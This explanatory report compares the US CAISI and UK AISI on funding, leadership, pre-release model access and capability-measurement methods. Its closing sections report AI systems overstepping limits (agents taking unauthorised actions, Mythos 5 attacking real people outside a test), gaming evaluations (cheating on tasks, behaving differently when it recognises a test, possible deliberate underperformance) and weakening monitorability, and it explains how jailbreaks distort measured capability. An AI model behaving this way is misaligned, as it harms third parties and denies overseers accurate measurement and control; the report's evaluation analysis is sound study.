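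Low pay cannot explain why CAISI is so much smaller than AISI, because the British pay limit is almost identical to the American one. AISI's staff, apart from its senior leaders, can earn up to £145,000 (about $195,000), and many of them turned down pay packages worth millions. CAISI has also attracted people who could earn far more elsewhere, such as its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, who used to lead research at OpenAI on making models behave as intended. Both bodies depend on people willing to take a large pay cut for a while, but AISI has the money to employ about three times as many.

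AISI may also have more people to choose from. CAISI requires its employees to be US citizens, according to NIST's *Careers at CAISI*. At AISI, the head of the red team (the staff who simulate attacks on models) is a 25-year-old American who went to London after Harvard instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco.

Conflict-of-interest rules can cost recruits more than the salary limits do. Salvador and colleagues write that people who join the US government from the AI industry must sell most of their shares in technology companies. The investor Ian Hogarth, who co-founded Britain's AISI and now chairs it, sold his stake in Anthropic after joining. Anthropic's value rose from about $4 billion at the beginning of 2023 to nearly $900 billion by mid-2026. A government could recruit more easily by dropping such rules, but its testers would then profit when the companies they test do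 well.

| | CAISI | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | $10 million, or about $15 million with the loan | About £66 million ($88 million) before the October increase |
| Staff | About 30 | Roughly 100 |
| Salary limit for most specialists | $195,200 | £145,000 (about $195,000) |
| Leadership in autumn 2026 | Acting director, who also runs NIST | Interim director |

Pay may not be CAISI's most immediate problem, because higher salaries do not help a body that is not recruiting. On 30 September 2026 its careers page listed six teams, including those for cyber attacks, chemistry and biology, and frontier models, and stated that each was "not hiring at this time". The page gives no reason. CAISI may have run out of money, it may be waiting for a permanent director, or someone may have told it to stop, and each of these would call for a different remedy.

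### Whether the small budget is a political choice

A small budget is a political choice in the sense that Congress votes for it. Whether it is also political interference depends on why Congress kept the budget small.

Kratsios indicated some of the administration's priorities at a House hearing on 14 January 2026, when he complained of "an unfortunate overemphasis on the evaluation of a small handful of frontier models" (Lima-Strong, 2026, *Transcript*). Nobody asked him how much money CAISI should have. He expected companies to use mostly smaller models adapted to particular purposes, so he thought NIST could do more good by working out how a bank or a hospital should measure its own models. This is a defensible view about where tests are most useful, and it gives an official who holds it a lawful reason to spend little on testing frontier models. If CAISI then tested few of them, it would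 be following political direction.

Democrats at the hearing were more concerned about cuts to NIST, the agency that houses CAISI. Suhas Subramanyam said that NIST had fired more than 400 employees. Kratsios replied that he was not familiar with those firings but defended reorganising agencies to suit the president's goals. Haley Stevens criticised a budget that took $325 million from NIST and eliminated 500 jobs. Congress instead gave NIST $392 million more than in the previous year, according to Federal Budget IQ, but did not increase CAISI's share.

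In July, Kratsios told the same House committee that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources". A day earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that one of its models had carried out a cyber attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. Kratsios's change in emphasis suggests that the administration's priorities were shifting in response to events, although his two statements are compatible. Someone can believe that frontier testing receives too much attention and still think $10 million is too little for it.

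Congress has been slower to move. Jay Obernolte, the Republican sponsor of the bill to write CAISI into law, thinks it needs close to $100 million a year, and the committee's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said she would have supported that sum. The bill would authorise $20 million. Transformer attributes this to a procedural rule that bills cannot authorise more than a ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee, and reports that the rule stopped attempts to add money before anyone formally introduced them. FedScoop reports instead that Obernolte offered an amendment for $100 million but withdrew it because nobody could yet know exactly what CAISI would need. Under either account, the ceiling is not a sign of hostility to CAISI. Even if the bill passes, appropriators would still have to provide the $20 million it authorises.

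The timing also counts against interference as the original cause. CAISI's $10 million dates from fiscal 2024, when Joe Biden was president. The Trump administration cannot have caused a shortage it inherited, and some of its allies want to end the shortage. Salvador and colleagues call CAISI "chronically underfunded".

However, the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 added to CAISI's workload by assigning it 17 tasks, from developing voluntary standards to analysing competition between countries. Even if CAISI did nothing else, the appropriation would provide less than $600,000 per task. Like Amtrak in Fukuyama's example, CAISI could fail without any political interference if it is given more tasks without a larger budget.

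### Burns, Fall and the empty post

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead CAISI. Transformer reports that the White House removed him four days into the job. According to MeriTalk, which cites the Washington Post, this happened after the White House realised that he had worked for Anthropic. The company was then in a dispute with the administration. It had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had declared it a supply-chain risk.

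A Commerce Department official gave a vaguer account, thanking Burns for his willingness to serve and saying that the department had decided to go in a different direction, according to *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026). Mitchell's sources said that Burns was still completing the hiring process when the department picked someone else. The accounts disagree about whether the administration fired a director or withdrew an appointment, but in both it reversed a choice Commerce had already made.

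If the reported reason is correct, whether Burns's removal was political interference depends on the motive behind it. A careful employer might object to Burns overseeing tests of models made by a company he had only recently left. But the department could have dealt with that conflict by making him sell any shares and keeping him out of decisions about Anthropic, and Christiano's past at OpenAI has not prevented him from holding a senior post at CAISI. If the White House removed Burns because it was quarrelling with his former employer, that would be interference, because the quarrel had nothing to do with his competence or with the evidence about any model.

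The public evidence favours the second version but doesn't settle it. The timing and the administration's open hostility to Anthropic both fit, but the specific reason comes from press reports, and Commerce has not confirmed it. A record showing that officials had considered and rejected ways of managing the conflict of interest would be much stronger evidence. It would also help to know whether the White House had objected to recruits from companies it was on good terms with.

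Chris Fall replaced Burns. He had directed the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term and was plainly qualified to manage scientists, so his appointment was not a case of political patronage displacing expertise. Commerce announced him as CAISI's "next Director" and praised his scientific leadership.

Fall resigned on 20 July, three months later. The department gave no reason, according to Reuters' *Head of US AI safety agency resigns* (2026). A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the appointment had always been temporary. Commerce's April statement to Mitchell did not mention this, though it may have been true. The official added that Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, had spent the past several weeks reviewing candidates for the post. Raman had taken office only on 30 June.

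Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, went further in a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, writing that, according to public reporting, the White House had "abruptly ousted" both men. The evidence that Fall was ousted is thin. Khanna wrote earlier in the letter that Fall had resigned, and the Transformer article it cites describes only the removal of Burns. Khanna asked Lutnick to justify both departures by 1 September.

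Raman became acting director while continuing to run NIST. Commerce said in July that it expected to name a permanent director within weeks. On 8 November, almost 16 weeks after Fall's resignation, the Associated Press reported that the post was still empty.

A vacant leadership post is not in itself evidence of political trouble. AISI has had an interim director, Adam Beaumont, since September 2025, and has continued to test major models and publish research under him. Beaumont was previously chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, and he works alongside an established chair and chief technology officer. By contrast, CAISI's acting director also has to run an entire standards agency, and the centre had already lost two leaders in four months. These facts do not prove that CAISI's tests are worse, but they make it less likely that anyone with authority is planning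 its recruitment or defending its budget.

### What politics does to expertise

*Testing Pendleton's Premise* (Lewis, 2007) compared the performance of federal programmes run by political appointees with that of programmes run by career civil servants. It used grades from 0 to 100 that George W. Bush's budget office had given to several hundred programmes. Those run by appointees scored about five or six points lower, after Lewis allowed for other differences between the programmes.

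On average, the appointees had more education and more varied careers than the career managers, but neither was related to their programmes' grades. The career managers had more experience in their own bureaus and stayed in their posts longer, and both were related to better grades. If the same holds for AI testing, replacing the director every few months would do damage even if each one were accomplished.

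*The Consequences of Presidential Patronage for Federal Agency Performance* (Gallo and Lewis, 2012) extended this work to about 1,000 programmes and found that they did worse under people from the president's campaign or party than under other appointees. On this evidence, Fall's background should have been less of a concern than his short stay.

Neither study can prove that appointees caused the lower grades, because presidents do not assign them at random. A president might send appointees to programmes that are already failing, or to contentious ones that anyone would struggle to run. The grades also measured how well officials had documented their goals and results, which is a different skill from detecting a dangerous AI model. But the White House's own budget office awarded the grades, so prejudice against the president's appointees is unlikely to explain the lower ones.

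Politics can also affect the experts below the director. Richardson (2019), in *Politicization and Expertise*, used a survey of American federal executives to study what happens when influence over policy shifts from career officials to political appointees. Career officials in more politicised agencies were more likely to intend to leave and invested less in developing their expertise. The lower investment would be hard to see from outside, because a body can keep all its staff while they stop learning. It would soon matter in AI testing, where a method can become outdated within months. But the survey could show only a correlation, and disillusioned officials may be quicker to see politics in their agency.

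The strongest evidence of cause and effect comes from Brazilian schools. *Political Turnover, Bureaucratic Turnover, and the Quality of Public Services* (Akhtari, Moreira and Trucco, 2022) compared towns where a new party had narrowly won the mayor's office with towns where the ruling party had narrowly held on. Because chance largely decides very close elections, the two groups of towns should otherwise have been similar. Where the party changed, the new government replaced many more municipal employees, both managers and ordinary staff. Test scores in the schools it controlled fell by 0.05 to 0.08 standard deviations. Schools outside the mayor's control in the same towns showed no such decline, so something else about the towns is unlikely to have caused it.

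The decline was small, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the distribution to about the 47th or 48th percentile. The researchers measured the effect of ordinary changes of party and did not suggest that the mayors wanted worse schools. Replacing staff for political reasons can therefore reduce a service's quality even if nobody interferes with the work itself. The effect may be a different size in AI testing, because Brazil has many people who can teach mathematics, whereas a testing body may depend on one or two who can judge whether a model's instructions for growing a virus would work.

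### When interference later looks like incapacity

These studies suggest how a short period of interference could cause a long shortage of skilled staff. In an invented example, a body has 30 specialists, loses 15 per cent of them in a normal year, and hires four or five replacements. A minister then removes the director, the yearly loss doubles to 30 per cent, and hiring stops. After two years the body has about 15 specialists. With the same hiring freeze but normal losses, it would have had about 22.

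Suppose the interference then ends and the body returns to its normal rates of loss and hiring. Five years later it would still have only about 23 specialists. An auditor visiting then would find too few staff, outdated tests and no political pressure. The auditor would be right to diagnose incapacity and recommend more money for recruitment, but a government that blamed incapacity alone would have no reason to prevent another removal.

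At CAISI, interference can explain only part of the weakness. The $10 million budget and the federal salary limits were in place before Burns arrived, and they are enough to explain most of the gap with AISI. Interference more plausibly explains the empty director's post, the pause in hiring and the staff departures that the Associated Press mentions, but all of these could also have come from a lack of money or from a new NIST director who wanted to review the centre before expanding it.

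The removal of Burns may have done harm mainly by discouraging others from applying. Most experts on frontier models work for a handful of companies. Anthropic employees who joined CAISI already had to accept a much lower salary and sell valuable shares, and now they also have reason to fear losing the job within a week because of their former employer. Researchers could test for this effect if CAISI released its applications and resignations by month. If the removal discouraged applicants, applications from Anthropic's staff should have fallen more after April 2026 than those from other companies' staff, whereas a general shortage of money would have affected them all alike.

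## Getting access to the models

AISI has several times CAISI's budget and staff, but these resources do not give it a right to see a model. In September 2026 Anthropic released one of its most capable models without letting AISI test it first, and the White House reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI to hold back later models. AISI's staff and budget stayed much the same throughout, so the episode comes close to isolating the effect of access.

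### What each kind of access reveals

When a developer lets outsiders test a model, it decides when they get access, how long they keep it, whether to switch off the model's safeguards, and how much to tell them about its own work.

Early access lets a tester find problems before anyone can exploit them. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), AISI's staff share what they find with the company, which tries to fix it and reports back. Testing after release can lead to the same fix, but by then other people may have exploited the problem. A developer that has let the public download a model cannot reliably recall the copies.

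To learn what a model can do, a tester needs a version without safeguards. Suppose a model can complete a hacking task in 80 per cent of attempts, but its safeguards block 95 per cent of them. The tester sees a success rate of 4 per cent, which an unprotected model that was bad at hacking might also score. If someone then finds a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards, the capable model's success rate jumps to 80 per cent. The tester also needs the ordinary version, because testing the unprotected one doesn't show how well the safeguards work.

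A short test, like a small budget, limits the number of attempts, so it can make a model look safer than it is. In April, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos became the first model to finish AISI's 32-step simulated attack, but it succeeded in only three of ten attempts, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. MLex reported that AISI has argued that cheaper evaluations can lead developers and policymakers to underestimate models.

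More time helps, but testers can still miss flaws. According to Anthropic's account in Quartz, the US government, AISI and other testers spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before their June launch without finding a universal jailbreak, one that works for almost any request. Days after the launch, the Commerce Department restricted both models over what officials later described as a narrower jailbreak.

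Some facts are available only from the developer's internal records. In September Anthropic published a review of four incidents in which its models had reached the open internet during supposedly closed tests. An outsider could not have discovered those incidents by testing the finished models. Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* summarises evidence to MPs that companies apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their models meet them. Outsiders cannot check those judgements without seeing the thresholds and the companies' own test results.

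### The voluntary agreements

CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, first got access to models through agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic signed in August 2024. The agreements covered testing before and after release but were not legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*).

CAISI later renegotiated its agreements with developers to match the priorities of the commerce secretary and the AI Action Plan, and in May 2026 it signed new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the new agreements also allow tests in classified settings. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and developers had often supplied versions with reduced or no safeguards.

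The AI Security Institute (AISI) also relies on voluntary cooperation. Kanishka Narayan (2025), now Britain's AI minister, told an MP in a written answer, *Artificial Intelligence*, that AISI had tested more than 30 models since November 2023. One was an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which AISI and its American counterpart tested jointly before its release in 2024.

A company can therefore withhold its next model from either body without breaking a contract. Computer Weekly reported in 2024 that a House of Commons committee was concerned about claims that AISI could not get some models before release, although developers had agreed to pre-release testing at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023.

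The American and British governments have very different leverage over the companies, though their written agreements look much alike. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone, according to the US Senate's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026). The department let some trusted partners use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June.

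A company that has been through this has a strong reason to agree to Washington's next voluntary request. Britain has no major AI developer and cannot put comparable pressure on the American ones. AISI "has no statutory power", according to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, can legally demand access to a model.

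### How AISI lost and regained access

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, but only to certain American organisations. It also released Fable 5.1, the same underlying model with stricter safeguards, to the general public, according to eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026). AISI could presumably use Fable 5.1 after release like any other customer. But it lost the chance to test Mythos 5.1, which has looser safeguards, and so to learn what the model could do for someone who got past the stricter ones.

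The Financial Times reported that this was the first major model that a developer had kept from AISI before launch, and that comparable American organisations had received it. Anthropic did not explain the decision, saying only that it was working with the US government to give more partners in the US and abroad access as soon as possible. Some British officials suspected that the US government had asked Anthropic to exclude AISI, but they had no confirmation, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic Denied Britain Access to a New AI Model*, a Russian-language summary of the Financial Times report.

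Later that month Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cybersecurity policy in the White House, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard. The two companies had just launched three more models, and ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reported that the request covered them.

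| Model | Developer | Release in 2026 | Did AISI test it before release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Anthropic | June | Yes |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 1 September | No |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | September | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 22 September | Reportedly not |
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | OpenAI | 22 September | Reportedly not |

On 12 October Narayan announced that AISI was evaluating "the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon". The White House had reversed its position after Narayan lobbied it, according to a Telegraph report cited in LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*.

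The announcement is weaker evidence of a reversal than it sounds. Gemini 4 Argon is Google's model, and the reported request concerned only OpenAI and Anthropic. Narayan did not name all the models AISI was testing or make clear whether Mythos 5.1 was among them. According to The Indian Express, he said he was "very confident" that AISI would be able to test the latest models, but also that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

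### Why AISI did not get the models

A lack of skill or money cannot explain why AISI did not test Mythos 5.1. AISI had helped test the model's predecessor in June, and it tested Astra at about the time Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1. Astra was hardly easier or safer to test, since OpenAI (2026) rated it as the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber ability, which means that with the right tools it can find previously unknown security flaws.

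Britain also got a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, over the summer, and by September Henry de Zoete had replaced AISI's interim director. Neither change gave Anthropic an obvious reason to exclude every organisation outside the United States.

How AISI ran its own tests is a more serious rival explanation. In August it disclosed that AI agents had taken unauthorised actions during evaluations in which it had deliberately allowed internet access. In *Artificial intelligence update*, a written statement to Parliament, Narayan (2026) said that AISI had stopped the relevant work, investigated, and begun to tighten its security. An American official could reasonably have concluded that AISI could not yet contain the models it tested, which would make technical incapacity part of the cause. However, OpenAI and Anthropic had reported similar incidents of their own, and OpenAI still gave AISI access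 to Astra.

The American official who spoke to Politico gave a different reason, saying that the White House wanted to review the models and make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. The official added that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model", Mint reported.

There is a reasonable security case for such a delay. If a model can find unknown flaws in software, a few weeks' head start gives defenders time to repair their systems. Someone could also steal an unreleased model from any organisation that holds it, so each additional holder adds risk. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) examined this problem in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a Google-supported paper for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank. Hurel said the risks of giving evaluators access "remain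 poorly mapped and inadequately standardised", according to Compare the Cloud's *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps*.

The stated policy fits Astra better than Mythos 5.1. The US government had reviewed Astra under a voluntary framework that can give officials access for up to 30 days before release, so AISI may have received it after the Americans did. American organisations were already using Mythos 5.1 while AISI still had no access. That would fit the policy only if securing American systems took longer than reviewing the model. Outsiders cannot check this, because the White House does not plan to publish the framework, according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026).

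The request can explain the decision on Mythos 5.1 only if officials made it before 1 September, and the press reports do not give its date. Anthropic may have acted on a request, anticipated one after its experience in June, or made its own commercial decision. In each case, AISI would have had no legal means of getting the model.

AISI's weakness was its lack of legal authority. Neither better training nor a guarantee of independence from British ministers, who were trying to restore its access, would have got it the model. Foreign officials changed what AISI could test, but this is not a clear case of political interference, because they gave a security reason and were dealing with companies in their own country.

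The loss could also affect Americans. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the withholding of Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent" and noted that AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI. Suppose one body receives only half of all dangerous models and detects 90 per cent of those, while another receives all of them and detects 60 per cent. The first body, though more skilled, would catch 45 per cent of all dangerous models, and the second would catch 60 per cent. If both could test every model and their mistakes were independent, together they would catch 96 per cent.

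### What Parliament learned

British MPs had already raised the risk at a hearing on 8 July, when Liam Byrne, chair of the Business and Trade Committee, asked Narayan how Britain could reduce its dependence on the United States, which had recently delayed British access to advanced models (*Oral evidence*, 2026). Narayan proposed securing enough computer chips, buying them from more suppliers and developing British technology in selected areas. These measures might give Britain more bargaining power over several years, but they would not get AISI an unreleased American model that autumn.

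Ministers were inconsistent about how much they would disclose. In January an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI their latest models before release. Narayan (2026) replied, in another written answer titled *Artificial Intelligence*, that the government does not give "a running commentary on models being tested". In May, when it had good news to report, the government told Parliament that AISI had engaged with all the frontier companies before they released their models, including Anthropic over Mythos, according to Westminster Brief.

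Narayan's written statement of 7 September described AISI's work with developers before release but did not mention Mythos 5.1. Anthropic had launched that model six days earlier without AISI having tested it. Also on 7 September, Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained to de Zoete that AISI had taken almost two months to respond to the committee's request for a meeting.

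De Zoete acknowledged the missing model in a letter to Byrne later that month. He wrote that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1, and pointed out that AISI had tested Astra. Neither statement shows how many other models AISI had requested and not received, so MPs could not tell whether Mythos 5.1 was an exception or part of a trend.

Since Narayan's announcement, the government has promised AISI the additional £120 million but not the power to demand access to models. In November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, and listed the lack of statutory powers among ten gaps in Britain's approach to AI safety. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, at the end of the month Burnham asked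 AI companies to be transparent and offered them independent evaluations by AISI, but the companies remain free to decline.

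## Measuring what a model can do

Once a body has obtained a model, it still has to turn thousands of attempts at tasks into a statement about what the model can do. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), dated three weeks after Z.ai released the model, explains how CAISI does this.

### Choosing the tasks and settings

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on nine benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule) covering cyber attacks, software, science and mathematics. ExploitBench contains 41 flaws in a component of the Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model gets the flawed version of the component and the patch that repairs it, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. In PortBench, which CAISI wrote and keeps private, the model rewrites a program in another programming language, and hidden tests check whether the new version works.

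The staff gave every model the same basic software for using tools and working in many steps, and limited how much text it could process on each task. For the ability tests, they used versions of the American models without the outer filters that block dangerous requests, but every model kept the refusals it had learned in training. They reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that they had installed GLM-5.2 correctly.

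These choices can change a score by more than its standard error. For the mathematics questions, CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai had recommended, and found that scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower without it. The standard errors on GLM-5.2's three mathematics scores were 0.8 to 1.4 percentage points.

### Combining the scores

A plain average would be misleading, because some tasks are much harder than others and not every model has attempted all of them. CAISI instead uses an approach based on item response theory, which psychologists developed to analyse exams. It gives each model a capability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ. The model's chance of solving the task is then

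p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model has a 50 per cent chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its capability. CAISI sets the scale so that every 400 extra points of capability multiply the odds of success by ten. A model at 1,000 points would solve 91 per cent of tasks at 600 and 9 per cent of tasks at 1,400.

Suppose Model X solves nine of ten tasks with a difficulty of 800, and Model Y solves three of ten with a difficulty of 1,400. X's odds of 9:1 put it about 380 points above its tasks, at roughly 1,180. Y's odds of 3:7 put it about 150 points below its tasks, at roughly 1,250. Y is therefore rated as more capable, even though it solved a third as many tasks as X.

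Ten tasks are far too few to be sure of this. The 95 per cent margin of error is about 360 points either way for X and 235 for Y, so the true order could easily be reversed. With 1,000 tasks, the margins would shrink to about 36 and 24 points, and the 70-point gap would be convincing.

Because nobody knows the difficulties in advance, a computer estimates them together with the capabilities by finding the values that best fit all the recorded successes and failures. A task that only the strongest models solve gets a high difficulty. CAISI's overall scale for the GLM-5.2 report used results from 35 models on 15 benchmarks, including some older ones.

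CAISI chose the simplest version of the theory, which assumes that a single number can describe a model's ability. A model that is excellent at mathematics but poor at hacking doesn't fit that assumption well, so CAISI also calculated a separate scale for cyber attacks.

### How far DeepSeek V4 trailed

CAISI (2026) had used the same approach in April on DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese model. V4 scored 800 points, with a margin of error of 28, compared with 999 for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 1,260 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. These scores imply that on a task V4 solves half the time, Opus 4.6 would succeed about 76 per cent of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93 per cent. CAISI judged V4 about as capable as GPT-5, which was eight months old, and concluded that V4 trailed the leading American models by about that long.

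DeepSeek's own results showed V4 performing as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old. CAISI's scores on individual benchmarks help explain the disagreement.

| Benchmark | What it tests | DeepSeek V4 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 96% | 94% | 99% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software (public) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
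| PortBench | Software (private) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cyber attacks | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning | 46% | 63% | 79% |

V4 nearly matched or beat Opus 4.6 in science and mathematics but fell well behind on the last three benchmarks. CAISI gave its five fields equal weight, so one benchmark of abstract reasoning counted as much as three of mathematics. Someone who wanted a model for scientific questions could reasonably side with DeepSeek. CAISI's estimate is more relevant to a body that worries about cyber attacks, although CAISI had to estimate V4's score on the cyber benchmark from a subset of the tasks.

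The margin of 28 points does not include the effect of this choice of benchmarks. If GPT-5 scored about the same as V4, the best American models gained roughly 460 points in eight months, or 57 a month. At that rate, the margin equals about two weeks of progress, while the choice of benchmarks accounts for much of the difference between a lag of two months and one of eight.

CAISI committed to its benchmarks before it saw the results, which is good protection against choosing ones that made a Chinese model look weak. DeepSeek's estimate is a poor independent check on CAISI's, because DeepSeek selected the benchmarks it reported and had a commercial interest in a small gap. Outsiders cannot fully repeat CAISI's work either, because PortBench is private and access to the ARC-AGI-2 tasks is restricted.

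CAISI's later report on GLM-5.2 is broadly consistent with a lag of several months. CAISI found that the model, released in June, matched an American model from December overall and one from February at cyber attacks. But CAISI produced both estimates using many of the same tasks, so they could share errors. A tester with different unpublished tasks would provide a better check.

### The joint test of Kimi K3

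AISI and CAISI together tested Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 16 July 2026. A week later they published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which covered ExploitBench and AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network.

Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench, ahead of GLM-5.2's 24 per cent. But it never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The most capable American models achieved this for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. On the simulated network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models completed it in six and seven.

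One success in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from below 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. The average step reached is more informative because it also reflects how far the nine failed attempts got.

UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once someone had given it a way in. They did not extend this conclusion to better-protected networks, because the simulated network had no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and an attack route deliberately built into it. They could also run only a selection of tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, so they based their estimate of its overall cyber ability on ExploitBench alone.

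Two weeks before GLM-5.2 received this score of 24 per cent, CAISI had given it 21.4 per cent on the same benchmark, with a standard error of 0.9. The joint assessment does not explain the difference, though a change in settings could account for it. The difference is too small to alter the conclusion about Kimi K3, but it is another reason not to treat error bars as covering every possible source of error.

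### Problems that every tester shares

Even the most skilled testers have to work with an immature science. One problem is that benchmarks go out of date. *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of research on AI evaluation (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), describes a study of 60 widely used benchmarks in which 29 had largely stopped separating the best models from each other. New benchmarks did not do much better, with 43 per cent of those less than two years old affected, compared with 55 per cent of those more than five years old.

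AISI's tasks also become outdated quickly. After several models had completed the 32-step attack, AISI built harder networks, including Zero Energy, which has stronger security and no planted attack route. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, never solved it. GPT-6 Astra, from September, and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Zero Energy went from too hard to too easy in about two months, so AISI cannot use it to tell which of the two newer models is the better hacker.

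Tasks can also leak into training data, so a model may repeat a memorized answer instead of working it out. Leaks are hard to prove, because a model may score lower on a private test than on a public one simply because the private test is harder. DeepSeek V4 scored 30 points lower on the private PortBench than on the public SWE-Bench Verified, while GPT-5.5 scored only 3 points lower. V4 may have been trained on the public tasks, but GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model, scored 32 points lower, so PortBench may just be harder for weaker models.

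Models that recognise tests are a more serious problem, because better tasks may solve it only until the next model. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that in 96 per cent of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in a test of its behaviour. The technical report behind the post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), found that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

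Recognising a test does not always make a model behave better. Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, whose study OpenAI has cited, compared how six models responded to warnings in a test and in similar real work. Depending on the model, the written reasoning mentioned being tested in 57 to 84 per cent of the test cases but only 5 to 24 per cent of the real ones. All six obeyed warnings less often in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). Models that guessed the test's purpose correctly obeyed 61 per cent of the time, compared with 23 per cent for those that thought it was about resisting malicious instructions, perhaps because the latter took the warning for a trick.

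The test still had some value. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* noted that models with better scores also tended to behave better in real use. A tester could therefore roughly rank the six models but could not tell how often any of them would ignore a warning.

The effect can also be the opposite. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to a task stating that it was part of a benchmark. Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34 to 7 per cent, while its predecessor's barely changed. peralice ran the experiment quickly, on a single task, and called the results tentative. But if both effects are real, testers cannot correct for test recognition by adding a fixed amount to every score.

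Two organisations can study the same behaviour and disagree about it. In nine of 43 runs of an AISI hacking test, Mythos 5 acted against real people and organisations outside the task, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). When AISI's researchers recreated the test, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people, as Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reported in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Newer models behaved better. Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this is because they were trained better or because they recognised the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

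Test recognition threatens measurements of ability in a different way. A model cannot fake a skill it lacks, but it could fail on purpose, and item response theory would treat those failures as a lack of ability. Apollo Research, a private testing company, looked for this in GPT-5.5 by giving it a reason to score below 50 per cent on a set of questions. OpenAI reported in the system card, the safety document published with the model, that GPT-5.5 still got 99.6 per cent right. That is reassuring, but in about half of those cases the model's reasoning showed clear signs that it had recognised the test.

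Cheating can make a model look more capable than it is. Many tests of AI agents check only the final result, so an agent can sometimes pass without doing the task. Suppose a model passes 70 of 100 equally difficult tasks but cheats on 15 of those 70. A tester who counts the 15 as successes reports 70 per cent, and one who counts them as failures reports 55. On CAISI's scale the two figures are about 110 points apart, four times the margin of error on DeepSeek V4's score. The true figure could lie anywhere between them, because the model might have solved some of the 15 without cheating.

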